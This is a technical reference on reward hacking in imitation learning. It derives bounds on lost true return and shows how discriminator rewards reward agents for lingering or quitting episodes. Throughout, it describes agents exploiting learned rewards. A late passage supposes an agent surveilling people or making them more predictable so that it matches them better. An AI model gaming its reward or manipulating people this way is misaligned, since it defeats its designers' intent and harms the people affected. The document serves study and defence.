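# Reward hacking in imitation learning: how rewards learned from demonstrations are exploited, and how to prevent it

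## From demonstrations to a reward, and what it means to exploit one

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot arm or a game-playing program, learns a behaviour from recordings of an expert performing it. Engineers use it when a task is easier to demonstrate than to score. For example, a person can guide a gripper to a mug fifty times in an afternoon, but would struggle to write a formula that correctly scores every way the gripper might move. Some methods copy the expert's actions directly. Others first use the demonstrations to build a reward, a number for each step that reflects how closely the agent's behaviour resembles the expert's, and then train the agent to collect as much reward as possible.

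That conversion can introduce error because the reward measures resemblance to the expert, in one chosen way and from a limited set of recordings, while the designer cares about the task. Behaviour that resembles the expert's by that measure but fails at the task will score well, and an optimiser that searches long enough may find it. The same problem occurs in reward-driven training generally. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising machine behaviour, several of them about agents that satisfied a task as literally stated without doing what was intended.

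A *learned reward* is a reward function computed from demonstrations by a trained model or a distance formula. An agent's *learned return* is its total reward under that function. Its *true return* is its total under the designer's intended objective, which the agent never observes. *Reward hacking* means increasing learned return in a way that reduces true return.

### States, policies and the occupancy measure

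Reinforcement learning trains agents by reward and divides time into steps. At each step the agent is in a *state* s, such as the joint angles of the arm and the position of the mug, and takes an *action* a, such as a motor command. The environment then moves to a new state. A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of every action in every state; a deterministic policy always chooses the same action in a given state. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

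Two policies can differ in thousands of states and still behave alike, because neither ever reaches those states. For the return, all that matters is where a policy goes and what it does there. The *occupancy measure* records this:

ρ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ_t γ^t · Pr(s_t = s and a_t = a, under π)

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to one. Take an agent that starts in a doorway, steps into a kitchen and stays there, with γ = 0.9. The doorway has 0.1 of the occupancy and the kitchen 0.9. If every step in the kitchen gives a reward of 1 and the doorway gives 0, the average reward over the occupancy is 0.9, and dividing by 1 − γ gives a return of 9. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that the expected return equals the average reward under the occupancy measure, divided by 1 − γ.

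An agent with the same occupancy measure as the expert therefore earns the same return under any reward that depends only on the current state and action, even one that nobody has written down. This is why an agent can learn to imitate the expert without knowing the true objective, by bringing its occupancy measure close to the expert's. The measure does not record the order in which states were visited.

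### Behavioural cloning and compounding error

The simplest method of imitation, *behavioural cloning*, trains an agent to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. It needs no reward and no further interaction with the environment. However, the demonstrations only cover states the expert visited. During deployment, one wrong action can take the agent to a state absent from the recordings, where its next prediction may be little better than a guess.

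Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, expressed the damage as a bound that two of them had proved earlier. Suppose the clone errs with probability ε on the expert's own states, each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and a run lasts T steps. The clone's total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε, and in some problems the excess grows with the square of T. The T is squared because a first mistake can happen at any of the T steps and can spoil every step that remains. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, isolated mistakes would add 0.1 to the cost of a run, while the bound for compounding mistakes is 10.

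Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), keeps consulting the expert during training. The current policy acts, the expert supplies the right action for every state it reaches, and the policy is retrained on all the old and new examples. The excess cost is then about uTε, where ε is now the error on states the policy itself visits and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the excess grows only in proportion to T. If recovery is impossible, u may be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

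*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert during training. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) identifies assumptions under which plain cloning avoids it when trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a clone according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. If the expert is deterministic, the class of candidate policies contains the expert's, and one set of parameters serves all time steps, the guaranteed shortfall grows only in proportion to T. If the total reward of a run also stays within a fixed range, the guaranteed shortfall does not depend on T. With a separate policy for each time step, the quadratic growth returns. In the paper's tests on a simulated walking robot and on the Atari game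 BeamRider, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the run.

The problem is worse with continuous controls, such as motor torques. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) demonstrates that a clone's error can then grow exponentially with the length of the run, even when the physical system is stable. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), the more favourable results for discrete actions do not carry over because they require a statistically closer estimate of the expert's policy than is achievable with continuous actions. The two papers differ somewhat on the remedy. *Action Chunking* treats the exponential growth as something no change to the learning procedure can prevent, and instead has the policy predict several actions at a time and the data collector explore. *The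 Pitfalls* reports preliminary evidence that richer kinds of policy may help. Exponential growth does not always occur with continuous controls, since the walking robot in the tests by Foster and colleagues also has them and showed no such growth.

Compounding error is the usual reason for learning a reward instead of cloning the expert, and on this evidence it is a good reason in robotics and a weaker one where actions are discrete. A learned reward lets the agent practise without the expert present. During training the agent reaches the states that its own mistakes lead to, and a reward that is higher near the expert's states gives it an incentive to return to them. The drawback is that training now searches for high scores and can exploit the reward, whereas a cloned policy, though it may be clumsy, has no score to exploit.

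### Three ways to get a reward from demonstrations

*Inverse reinforcement learning* assumes that the expert is pursuing some unknown reward and looks for a reward that would explain the demonstrations. A policy is then trained on that reward. Many rewards explain the demonstrations equally well. For instance, if the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, including the expert's. The method therefore needs another rule for choosing among the candidates.

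A *discriminator* is a classifier that learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's. One of several formulas converts its output into a reward, which is high when the discriminator classifies the agent's behaviour as the expert's. The standard example is generative adversarial imitation learning (Ho and Ermon, 2016), in which the discriminator and the policy train against each other.

A *distance-based reward* uses a formula instead of a classifier to reward the agent for being close to the recorded states. One such method, optimal transport reward labelling, matches the states of a run to those of a demonstration and penalizes each step by its share of the total distance between matched states.

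The three approaches are closely related. Zhu and colleagues restate Ho and Ermon's argument that, once the unknown reward is eliminated from the equations, the best-known form of inverse reinforcement learning amounts to matching the agent's occupancy measure to the expert's. Either a discriminator or a transport distance can measure the gap between the two.

### Transport plans and the Wasserstein distance

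Comparing two occupancy measures point by point is uninformative when they do not overlap. If the agent is always at position 0 on a line and the expert is always at position 1, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure built on ratios of probabilities, is infinite. It is also infinite if the expert is at position 100, so it doesn't show which way the agent should move. Optimal transport instead measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

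Let the agent spend half its time at position 0 and half at position 4, and the expert half at 1 and half at 5. A *transport plan* is a table of how much of each agent state goes to each expert state. Its rows must add up to the agent's shares and its columns to the expert's. One such plan is:

| | Expert at 1 | Expert at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent at 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Agent at 4 | 0 | 0.5 |

The *ground cost* is the cost of matching one state to another. If it is ordinary distance, this plan costs 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. The crossed plan, which sends 0 to 5 and 4 to 1, costs 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 3 = 4, and mixtures of the two plans have costs in between. The lowest possible total, here 1, is the *Wasserstein distance* between the two distributions. Some versions use a power of the distance as the ground cost and take the corresponding root of the lowest total.

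Suppose instead that the ground cost depends only on the gripper, which is closed at positions 0 and 5 and open at positions 1 and 4. The ground cost is 0 if the gripper states agree and 1 if they don't. The crossed plan now has a total of 0, so the agent's behaviour counts as a perfect match for the expert's even though the agent is never in a place the expert visited. (Zhu and colleagues would call this total a transport cost and keep the name Wasserstein for ground costs that are distances or powers of distances.) They describe the ground cost as a modelling choice, and it is an early place to look for exploits because the agent can use any difference that doesn't add to it.

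### When two rewards are hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition. Take two reward functions with returns J₁ and J₂, and a set of policies Π. The pair is *hackable* on Π if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A pair of reward functions is *unhackable* on a set of policies Π if no switch from one policy π in Π to another, π′, raises the learned return J₁ while lowering the true return J₂.

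Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the learned reward counts only the attic, the learned and true rewards form a hackable pair, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. If the learned reward counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or does not. The pair becomes hackable if the robot can randomise. Cleaning only the kitchen has a learned return of 0 and a true return of 1, while cleaning only the attic with probability 0.1, and otherwise nothing, has a learned and true return of 0.1. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the learned return by 0.1 but lowers the true return by 0.9.

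Skalse and colleagues proved that this fragility is typical. Over the set of all stochastic policies (fixed rules that may randomise in each state), two rewards are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same return or both put all policies in the same order. This is because a return is a sum of visit counts (the occupancy measure before scaling by 1 − γ) weighted by the rewards, so each reward function has one direction in the space of possible visit counts in which its return rises fastest. If the two directions differ, some small step raises one return and lowers the other. Where the policy set has room in every direction, that step ends at another permitted policy, so the pair is hackable.

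The theorem still applies if training discards all policies except those with a high learned return. The set of policies within any fixed margin of the best learned return includes policies that can change slightly in any direction without leaving the set. The same is true of the set of nearly deterministic policies.

For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues showed that every reward forms an unhackable pair with some other reward that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, which is that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, every non-constant return increases in one direction along the line, so any two such returns rank the policies in either the same order or opposite orders. The paper also rederives the result for stochastic policies as a special case of a more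 general theory.

The practical importance of this result is debatable. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions. A neural network with fewer parameters than there are independent choices to make can represent only a lower-dimensional subset of the possible policies. For such infinite sets, Skalse and colleagues give one example where an unhackable partner exists and one where the same construction fails. They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and they recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting and validating the policy before deployment. They also say that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. Their definition counts even harmless disagreements between rewards. For example, a dishwashing robot could in principle follow a policy that solves climate change but earns a low learned return, though training on dishes is very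 unlikely to produce that policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this definition too restrictive and proposes one based on correlation.

### Exploitable slack

A test that nearly every learned reward fails is of little help in choosing between two of them. The more useful quantity is how much an exploit could cost. *Exploitable slack* is a working definition of that quantity, made for this reference and not a standard term. It is the largest loss of true return, relative to the expert, among policies whose learned return is within a stated margin of the expert's or above it. Write L for the learned return, J for the true return, E for the expert's policy and m ≥ 0 for the margin:

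slack(m) = max { J(E) − J(π) : π in Π, L(π) ≥ L(E) − m }

The margin allows for the fact that training rarely reaches the expert's learned return exactly. Slack is never negative, provided that Π includes the expert, and it can only grow as the margin widens. Consider three policies:

| Policy | Learned return | True return | Loss against the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Near-copy | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
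| Exploiter | 10.4 | 1 | 9 |

At margin zero, the expert and the exploiter qualify, and the slack is 9. At margin 0.2, the near-copy also qualifies, and the slack is still 9. If some restriction on training removes the exploiter from Π, the slack falls to 0 at margin zero and to 0.5 at margin 0.2, though the reward has not changed. Slack therefore depends on the set of policies as well as the reward. The expert scores higher than the near-copy on both returns, so a designer who checks only behaviour close to the demonstrations will find nothing wrong.

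Positive slack and hackability do not imply each other, as the cleaning robot shows. Suppose the expert cleans all three rooms. The reward that covers the attic and the bedroom is unhackable for a robot that does not randomise, but its slack at margin zero is 1, because a robot that skips only the kitchen earns as much as the expert. A reward of 1 for the attic, 2 for the bedroom and 4 for the kitchen is hackable, because cleaning only the kitchen earns more than cleaning the other two rooms. Its slack at margin zero is still 0, because only a robot that cleans all three rooms reaches the expert's learned return of 7.

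### Failures that are not exploits

An agent trained on a learned reward can do badly without exploiting it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) separates *reward gaming*, in which the agent benefits from a mistake in the reward function, from the *reward-result gap*, in which the agent fails to learn the behaviour that the reward favours. In its example of gaming, from Atari games, researchers froze a trained reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Over time, the return under the learned reward rose while the game score collapsed. The problem persists in newer and larger systems, and Dharna and colleagues conclude that models trained on internet-scale data can make it worse.

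In a reward-result gap, the policy's learned return is low as well as its true return. For example, if the expert scores 10 on both, a policy with a learned return of 3 and a true return of 2 has not learned. The reward may be too sparse or badly scaled, the agent may have explored too little, or training may have stalled. An exploiter also has a poor true return, but its learned return is high. The distinction matters because more training or a stronger optimiser may help an agent that has not learned, but is likely to make an exploiter worse.

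Copying a flawed expert is a separate problem from exploiting a learned reward. If the demonstrator drives too close to the car in front, an agent that does the same has learned exactly what the demonstrations show. Its learned and true returns both match the expert's, and its loss against the expert is zero, however poor the driving. Foster and colleagues' theory of cloning also measures the shortfall from the expert, without assuming that the expert is optimal. Leike and colleagues count this dependence on the expert as a limit of demonstrations, which require a user who can already perform the task well. Better demonstrations would fix the bad driving, but a more exact measure of resemblance would only lead the agent to copy it more faithfully. A policy that drives better than the expert in an unfamiliar way may also earn a low learned return, which is a drawback of imitation that exploitable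 slack does not measure.

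## What a close match to the demonstrations guarantees

An agent with exactly the expert's occupancy measure earns the expert's true return. Training does not reach an exact match, so a designer needs to know how much true return an agent can lose when the match is close. That depends on how quickly the true reward can change between behaviours that are similar under the ground cost.

### Deriving the bound

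Write x and y for two state-action pairs and c(x, y) for the ground cost of matching them. Suppose the true reward r never changes by more than L per unit of ground cost:

|r(x) − r(y)| ≤ L · c(x, y) for all x and y.

A function with this property is *L-Lipschitz*. (Here L is a limit on slope, whereas in the formula for exploitable slack it stood for the learned return.) The guarantee follows in four steps.

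1. True return is the average reward over the occupancy measure, divided by 1 − γ. The expert's lead over the agent, J(E) − J(π), is therefore the difference between their average rewards, divided by 1 − γ.
2. Take any transport plan between the two occupancy measures, and let Γ(x, y) be the amount of expert pair x that it matches to agent pair y. The plan's rows and columns add up to the two measures, so the difference between the average rewards equals Σ Γ(x, y) · [r(x) − r(y)].
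3. Each bracket is at most L · c(x, y), so the whole sum is at most L times the plan's total cost.
4. This is true of every plan, including the cheapest, whose total cost is the Wasserstein distance W.

The result is

J(E) − J(π) ≤ L/(1 − γ) · W(ρ_E, ρ_π).

Swapping the two policies gives the same limit on how far the agent can outperform the expert, so a close match rules out large gains as well as large losses.

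The previous section's example on a line reaches this limit. The agent spent half its time at 0 and half at 4, while the expert spent half at 1 and half at 5, and the distance between the two distributions was 1. If the reward is one fifth of the position, L is 0.2. The expert then averages a reward of 0.6 per step and the agent 0.4, a difference of 0.2, which is exactly L times the distance. With γ = 0.9, the agent's discounted return is 2 lower than the expert's.

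No tighter bound is possible from L and W alone when the ground cost is a distance. Zhu and colleagues explain this with Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, the theorem that the Wasserstein distance equals the largest difference in averages that any function with slope at most 1 can produce. Some reward with slope L therefore attains the bound. In apprenticeship learning, a policy must earn about as much as the expert whatever the unknown reward is. *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) used the duality to turn this requirement into a training method that minimises the Wasserstein distance between occupancy measures, plus a term that favours randomness.

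The bound also limits exploitable slack. Suppose the learned return is the negative of the Wasserstein distance to the expert. Then any policy whose learned return is within a margin m of the expert's is at most m from the expert, and the slack is at most L · m/(1 − γ).

### What the numbers mean

Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 and let γ = 0.99, so that the highest possible return is 100.

| L | Wasserstein distance | Limit on lost true return |
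|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 200 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 2 |

With L = 1, a distance of 0.02 guarantees that the agent loses no more than 2 points out of 100. If the reward instead jumps from 0 to 1 within a distance of 0.01 when the task succeeds, as when a peg drops into its socket, L is 100 and the limit on the loss is 200. That limit guarantees nothing, because no policy can lose more than 100 points. To bring the limit back to 2, the agent would have to match the expert a hundred times more closely.

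The guarantee is weak because an agent can match the expert closely and still score far worse. If the expert's peg sits in the socket at every step and the agent's peg rests 0.01 short of it at every step, the distance between them is 0.01, but the agent loses all 100 points.

A small distance can't be interpreted without an estimate of L in the same units. Recording positions in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the distance by 100 and divides L by 100, so the bound stays the same even though the reported distance looks much worse.

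Four premises deserve a check before anyone relies on the bound:

- The true reward may jump, as with the peg. L is then very large, or infinite if the jump happens at a single point.
- The true reward may depend on the order of events, which an occupancy measure barely records. With γ = 0.99, swapping two consecutive steps moves at most 0.0001 of the probability.
- The true reward may depend on something the ground cost omits. If two pairs cost nothing to match but earn different rewards, no finite L exists. A ground cost that tracks the position of a mug and ignores whether it is upright has this defect.
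- The recordings may misrepresent the expert. Designers measure the distance to a few demonstrations, while the bound uses the expert's full occupancy measure. If the agent is 0.02 from the recordings and the recordings are 0.03 from the expert's usual behaviour, the true distance may be as much as 0.05.

I expect the third premise to matter most in designs that compare features instead of full states, because a variable missing from the features does not affect the measured distance.

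A designer can check for jumps by looking at how the task defines success, but can test for an omitted variable only after thinking of it.

### Close actions are weaker evidence than close occupancy

The bound assumes that the reward is smooth but assumes nothing about the environment. *How does Your RL Agent Explore?* (2024), which relies on a similar bound, points out that this is a weaker assumption than smoothness of the whole decision problem. Guarantees that start from the agent's actions need stronger assumptions.

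Maran, Metelli and Restelli (2022), in *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions*, bound a clone's loss by a multiple of the average Wasserstein distance between its actions and the expert's on the expert's own states. The multiplier is the slope of the clone's value function, which gives the expected return from each state and first action. That slope can be infinite even when the reward and the environment are both smooth. In their example, the state is a number between −1 and 1, each step multiplies it by 1.15 until it reaches one of those limits, and the reward is proportional to the state. Two starting points on either side of zero end up at opposite limits, however close they were. If the reward equals the state, the slope at zero is about 7.27 with a discount factor of 0.75, but infinite with a discount factor of 0.9, because 0.9 × 1.15 exceeds 1.

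They think the known condition that rules this out is often unrealistic. They prove that smooth problems always satisfy a weaker form of smoothness, in which the change in value is limited by a power of the distance, but this gives a weaker guarantee. Adding noise to the expert's actions while recording gives a stronger guarantee, but the clone is then measured against the noisy expert, who may perform worse.

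Fan and Ramadge (2020) note in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that a small push on a robot's leg may make it fall and collect many negative rewards. A comparison of actions could miss this danger, but the distance between occupancy measures grows when the robot falls, because the occupancy measure includes the time spent on the floor. Designers should therefore measure that distance on runs of the finished policy instead of inferring it from small action errors.

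Another way to compare occupancy measures is *total variation*, the share of probability that two distributions do not have in common. It equals the lowest transport cost when identical pairs cost 0 and all other pairs cost 1. With these costs, any reward between 0 and 1 has an L of at most 1, however sharply it jumps. The loss is then at most the total variation divided by 1 − γ, a result that Fan and Ramadge prove directly. But total variation counts any two different pairs as equally far apart. Maran and colleagues describe a clone whose every action differs slightly from a deterministic expert's. The total variation between their actions is 1, its maximum, while the Wasserstein distance stays small. The Wasserstein distance is therefore more useful when the clone's behaviour is close to the expert's but does not overlap with it, provided the reward has no sharp jumps.

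Fan and Ramadge also compare cloning with generative adversarial imitation learning. If ε measures the remaining mismatch and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their limits on the loss are

- √(ε/2)/(1 − γ)² for cloning, and
- √(2ε)/(1 − γ) for the adversarial method, if its discriminator is well trained.

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0002, the limit is 100 for cloning and 2 for the adversarial method. This comparison somewhat favors the adversarial method, because the same ε is harder to reach with that method. For cloning, ε measures mismatched actions on the expert's states, while for the adversarial method it measures mismatched occupancy. Cloning can also avoid the squared term under the assumptions Foster and colleagues identified.

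### Why demonstrations do not fix the reward

The bound holds only if the true reward is smooth, but nobody needs to know that reward. Inferring a reward and then optimising it is harder, because many rewards fit the same recordings. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* that this ambiguity makes it impossible to recover a reward close to the true one, even with complete knowledge of the expert's policy and the environment.

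The *feasible reward set* contains every reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) include a reward in this set if no achievable occupancy measure has a higher average reward than the expert's. They scale rewards to be non-negative and sum to one over all state-action pairs.

No policy scores higher than the expert under a feasible reward, but a policy that fails the task may still score the same as the expert, as every policy does under a constant reward. A feasible reward can therefore have the largest possible slack at margin zero.

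Other members of the set are harmless until the environment changes. *Reward shaping* gives every state s a potential Φ(s) and replaces the reward r with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − Φ(s) + the expected value of Φ at the next state.

If a run has a fixed length, no discounting, and zero potential after the last step, all the potentials cancel except the one at the start. Xu and colleagues use this to show that shaping does not change the difference in return between any two policies. Training on a shaped version of the true reward is therefore as safe as training on the true reward, as long as the environment stays the same. But the formula includes the next state, so the shaped reward depends on the original environment.

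In a house with two doors, the left door leads to a room with a charger and the right door to an empty room. The true reward is 1 for being in the charging room at the second step. If the charging room has a potential of 1 and everything else has a potential of 0, the shaped reward is 1 for choosing the left door and 0 for being in the charging room. Both rewards total 1 for going left and 0 for going right, so no recording made in this house can distinguish them. If the rooms are then swapped, going right earns the true reward, but an agent that maximises the shaped reward still goes left and gets a true return of 0.

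A recording of the expert going right in the second house would rule out a reward for going left. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, in general, a recovered reward transfers only to environments whose dynamics overlap enough with those of the original. Earlier work had shown that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics can resolve the ambiguity about the reward. The paper proposes algorithms for choosing which environments to record in, which is useful when rearranging the environment is easier than collecting another demonstration.

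Adding demonstrators can narrow the set of possible rewards within a single environment. Kim and colleagues study several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared limit on how far short of optimal they fall, and keep only the rewards consistent with all of them. A new demonstrator never enlarges this set, and is certain to shrink it if their declared limit is below α/n, where n is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and α is the share of time the new demonstrator spends outside those pairs.

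The proof can use a single bad reward, which assigns 1/n to each of the n familiar pairs and 0 to all others. The earlier demonstrators all get the maximum under it. The newcomer, who spends a fraction α of the time on unfamiliar pairs, falls α/n short of the maximum. If that gap exceeds the declared shortfall, the reward is inconsistent with the new data. With 20 familiar pairs and α = 0.1, the declared shortfall must be below 0.005 for the new data to rule out this reward.

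Their theory also shows that enough coverage can recover the rewards that make the best behaviour optimal, even without a near-optimal demonstrator. A standard maximum-entropy estimator and a standard ranking-based one can each keep a fixed error on data where the feasible-set error is arbitrarily small. These results depend on the demonstrator's shortfall being declared truthfully, because understating it can exclude the true reward. The constant reward also remains in the set, since it is consistent with any demonstrator, so the designer still needs a rule for choosing a reward from the set or a way to plan cautiously over several of them.

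### Low error on the data, high regret

A designer who has some true reward values might test a learned reward by its average error on a sample of behaviour. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low *regret*, the shortfall in true return from the best available policy. They also proved that for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions permit high regret.

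Suppose there are 1,000 state-action pairs, the data cover them equally, and the learned reward has an average error of ε. The error on any one pair is then at most 1,000ε. With γ = 0.99, the return computed from the learned reward is off by at most 100,000ε for any policy. The policy that scores best under the learned reward can therefore fall short of the best policy by up to 200,000ε, because its own return may be overestimated and the best policy's return underestimated. To guarantee a loss below 2 points out of 100, the average error must be below 0.00001, which is far more accuracy than an ordinary test would establish.

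A learned reward can have a small average error on the data and still allow a large loss of true return. Suppose a bad policy circles in a corner that contains 0.5% of the data. The learned reward is 1 in that corner, where the true reward is 0, and is correct everywhere else. Its average error is 0.005, but the bad policy earns the highest possible learned return and may lose all 100 points of true return. If the data consist only of expert demonstrations, they may include nothing from that corner. The average error is then exactly zero, and the loss can be just as large.

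Training causes this mismatch by moving the policy away from the data on which the designer measured the error. Fluri and colleagues found that similar problems persist when training penalises departures from a reference policy, as is common in language-model training. The Wasserstein bound avoids this problem because it uses the trained policy's occupancy measure, whereas reward error is measured before the policy is optimised for that reward.

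### Is imitation comparatively safe?

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that many plans for aligning AI depend on helper systems, such as reward models, which the main system may learn to exploit. FAR.AI considers imitation less risky because the only optimisation pressure is to match a dataset's distribution. The closest equivalent to reward hacking would be overfitting, which it calls relatively benign. The post's subjective ratings of exploitation risk are low to medium for cloning and supervised fine-tuning, and high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward, including inverse reinforcement learning.

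The claim is therefore about cloning, and it does not cover most of the methods that turn demonstrations into a reward. Those methods also aim to match a distribution, but they use a helper to score the match. If the true reward is smooth and the ground cost includes everything that matters, a close match limits the loss, and the bound supports the reassuring view. If either premise fails, the pressure to match can leave the peg resting just outside the socket, which is a worse failure than overfitting.

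One reader of the post objected that an agent able to act in the world could exploit even an imitation objective. It might imitate people poorly at first while it installs surveillance or makes them more predictable, and then imitate them more accurately. Whether this benefits the agent depends on whether it can change what it is compared with.

Suppose each step has a mismatch between 0 and 1, and ordinary imitation has a mismatch of 0.2 at every step. With γ = 0.99, the first ten steps carry about 0.096 of the total weight. If the agent spends them on a detour with a mismatch of 1 and then predicts people perfectly, its weighted average mismatch falls from 0.2 to about 0.096. If the agent is instead compared with fixed recordings, the detour doesn't reduce the mismatch at later steps, and the average rises to about 0.28.

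Cloning on a fixed dataset therefore does not reward the detour. A trained model might still acquire an internal goal of resembling people as they currently are, and that goal would favour the detour. A reward for doing what a human labeller would choose in the same state does favour the detour, but an agent would have trouble discovering it by trial and error because the benefit comes so late.

The bound doesn't protect against this exploit because it compares the agent only with the expert's current behavior. If the agent has made people easier to predict and worse at the task, it can match them perfectly and perform as well as they do now, but much worse than they did before. Fixed recordings prevent this exploit, but they don't address a discontinuous reward or a ground cost that leaves something out.

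## Discriminator rewards: sign, scale and episode length

The bound in the previous section compares occupancy measures that each sum to one, which assumes that every run continues forever. But most training tasks end when the agent succeeds, fails or runs out of time. In these tasks, an agent trained on a discriminator's reward can raise its learned return by changing how long an episode lasts, without behaving any more like the expert.

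### How GAIL trains a policy

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced the method, known as GAIL, as a loop:

1. Run the current policy and record the state-action pairs it visits. These recordings are *rollouts*.
2. Train the discriminator to tell these pairs from the expert's. For each pair it outputs a number D between 0 and 1, read here as the probability that the pair came from the expert.
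3. Convert D into a reward for each pair in the rollouts.
4. Update the policy to earn more of this reward, in a step small enough that a noisy estimate can't change the policy much. Then return to step 1.

For a perfectly trained discriminator,

D(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) / [ρ_E(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a)].

A pair that makes up 3% of the expert's occupancy and 1% of the agent's has a D of 0.75. Once the two measures match, D is 0.5 everywhere and the discriminator does no better than chance. Ho and Ermon proved that the loop's objective, apart from a term that favours randomness, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures. This divergence compares each measure with the average of the two, so it stays finite even when they do not overlap. In practice the discriminator is trained on limited data and may rely on differences unrelated to the task.

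Papers define D differently. In Ho and Ermon's paper, D is the probability that a state-action pair came from the agent, and the policy minimises log D as a cost. If D is instead the probability that the pair came from the expert, the same rule becomes a reward of −log(1 − D). *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives a training objective that makes D high for the agent, but its reward formulas only make sense if D is high for the expert. An engineer who copies a formula from one convention into code written for the other can reverse the reward, so that the agent gets the most reward when it behaves least like the expert. Checking that a trained discriminator gives the demonstrations a higher reward than the rollouts of an untrained policy will catch this mistake.

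### Three ways to convert D into a reward

Three conversions are common. With natural logarithms, they give these rewards:

| D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | −1.20 | −0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

All three rewards increase with D, so they rank pairs in the same order, from least to most like the expert. However, −log(1 − D) is always positive, log D is always negative, and their sum, log D − log(1 − D), can be either. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a 2017 relative of GAIL, uses this sum as its reward.

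If every episode lasts equally long, adding a constant to the reward adds the same amount to every policy's return, so the best policy stays the same. If lengths vary, adding b to each step adds b · (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) to the return of an episode of T steps. A positive b therefore rewards the agent for continuing, and a negative b penalizes it.

### How the sign pays an agent to linger or to quit

Suppose an episode ends when a robot picks up a mug or knocks it off the table. With γ = 0.99, the learned returns of three behaviours are:

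| Behaviour | D at each step | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the mug in 20 steps | 0.5 | 12.6 | −12.6 | 0 |
| Hover near the mug forever | 0.3 | 35.7 | −120.4 | −84.7 |
| Knock the mug off after two steps | 0.1 | 0.2 | −4.6 | −4.4 |

Under −log(1 − D), hovering receives about half as much reward per step as finishing, but the reward never stops, so its return passes that of the finished task after 44 steps. Hovering forever has a higher return than finishing at any D above about 0.12, although at that threshold the discriminator assigns an 88% probability that the behaviour isn't the expert's. The hovering robot never completes the task, yet its learned return exceeds the expert's, so at margin zero the exploitable slack is at least the whole value of picking up the mug.

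Under log D, the reward at every step is negative, so the agent does best by ending the episode quickly. Knocking the mug off the table gives a total reward of −4.6, compared with −12.6 for picking it up. Researchers call the preference for long episodes *survival bias* and the preference for short ones *termination bias*.

The two-signed conversion ranks the three behaviours correctly here, but it fails when D is low everywhere, which can happen early in training because the discriminator can easily spot an unskilled agent. If D is 0.1 at every step, picking up the mug in 20 steps earns a total reward of −44, while knocking it off after two steps earns −4.4, so knocking it off scores higher. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents trained with this conversion commonly learned to end episodes early for this reason.

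Retraining the discriminator on the agent's behaviour may not solve the problem, even though D should fall wherever the agent lingers. Kostrikov and colleagues give a small example. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent goes from state 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. Half of each policy's steps go from 1 to 2, so D is 0.5 for that step. The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the agent's, so D is 2/3. The step back never appears in the demonstrations and earns about 0. With the reward −log(1 − D), natural logarithms and γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44, even though the discriminator has been perfectly trained on this detour.

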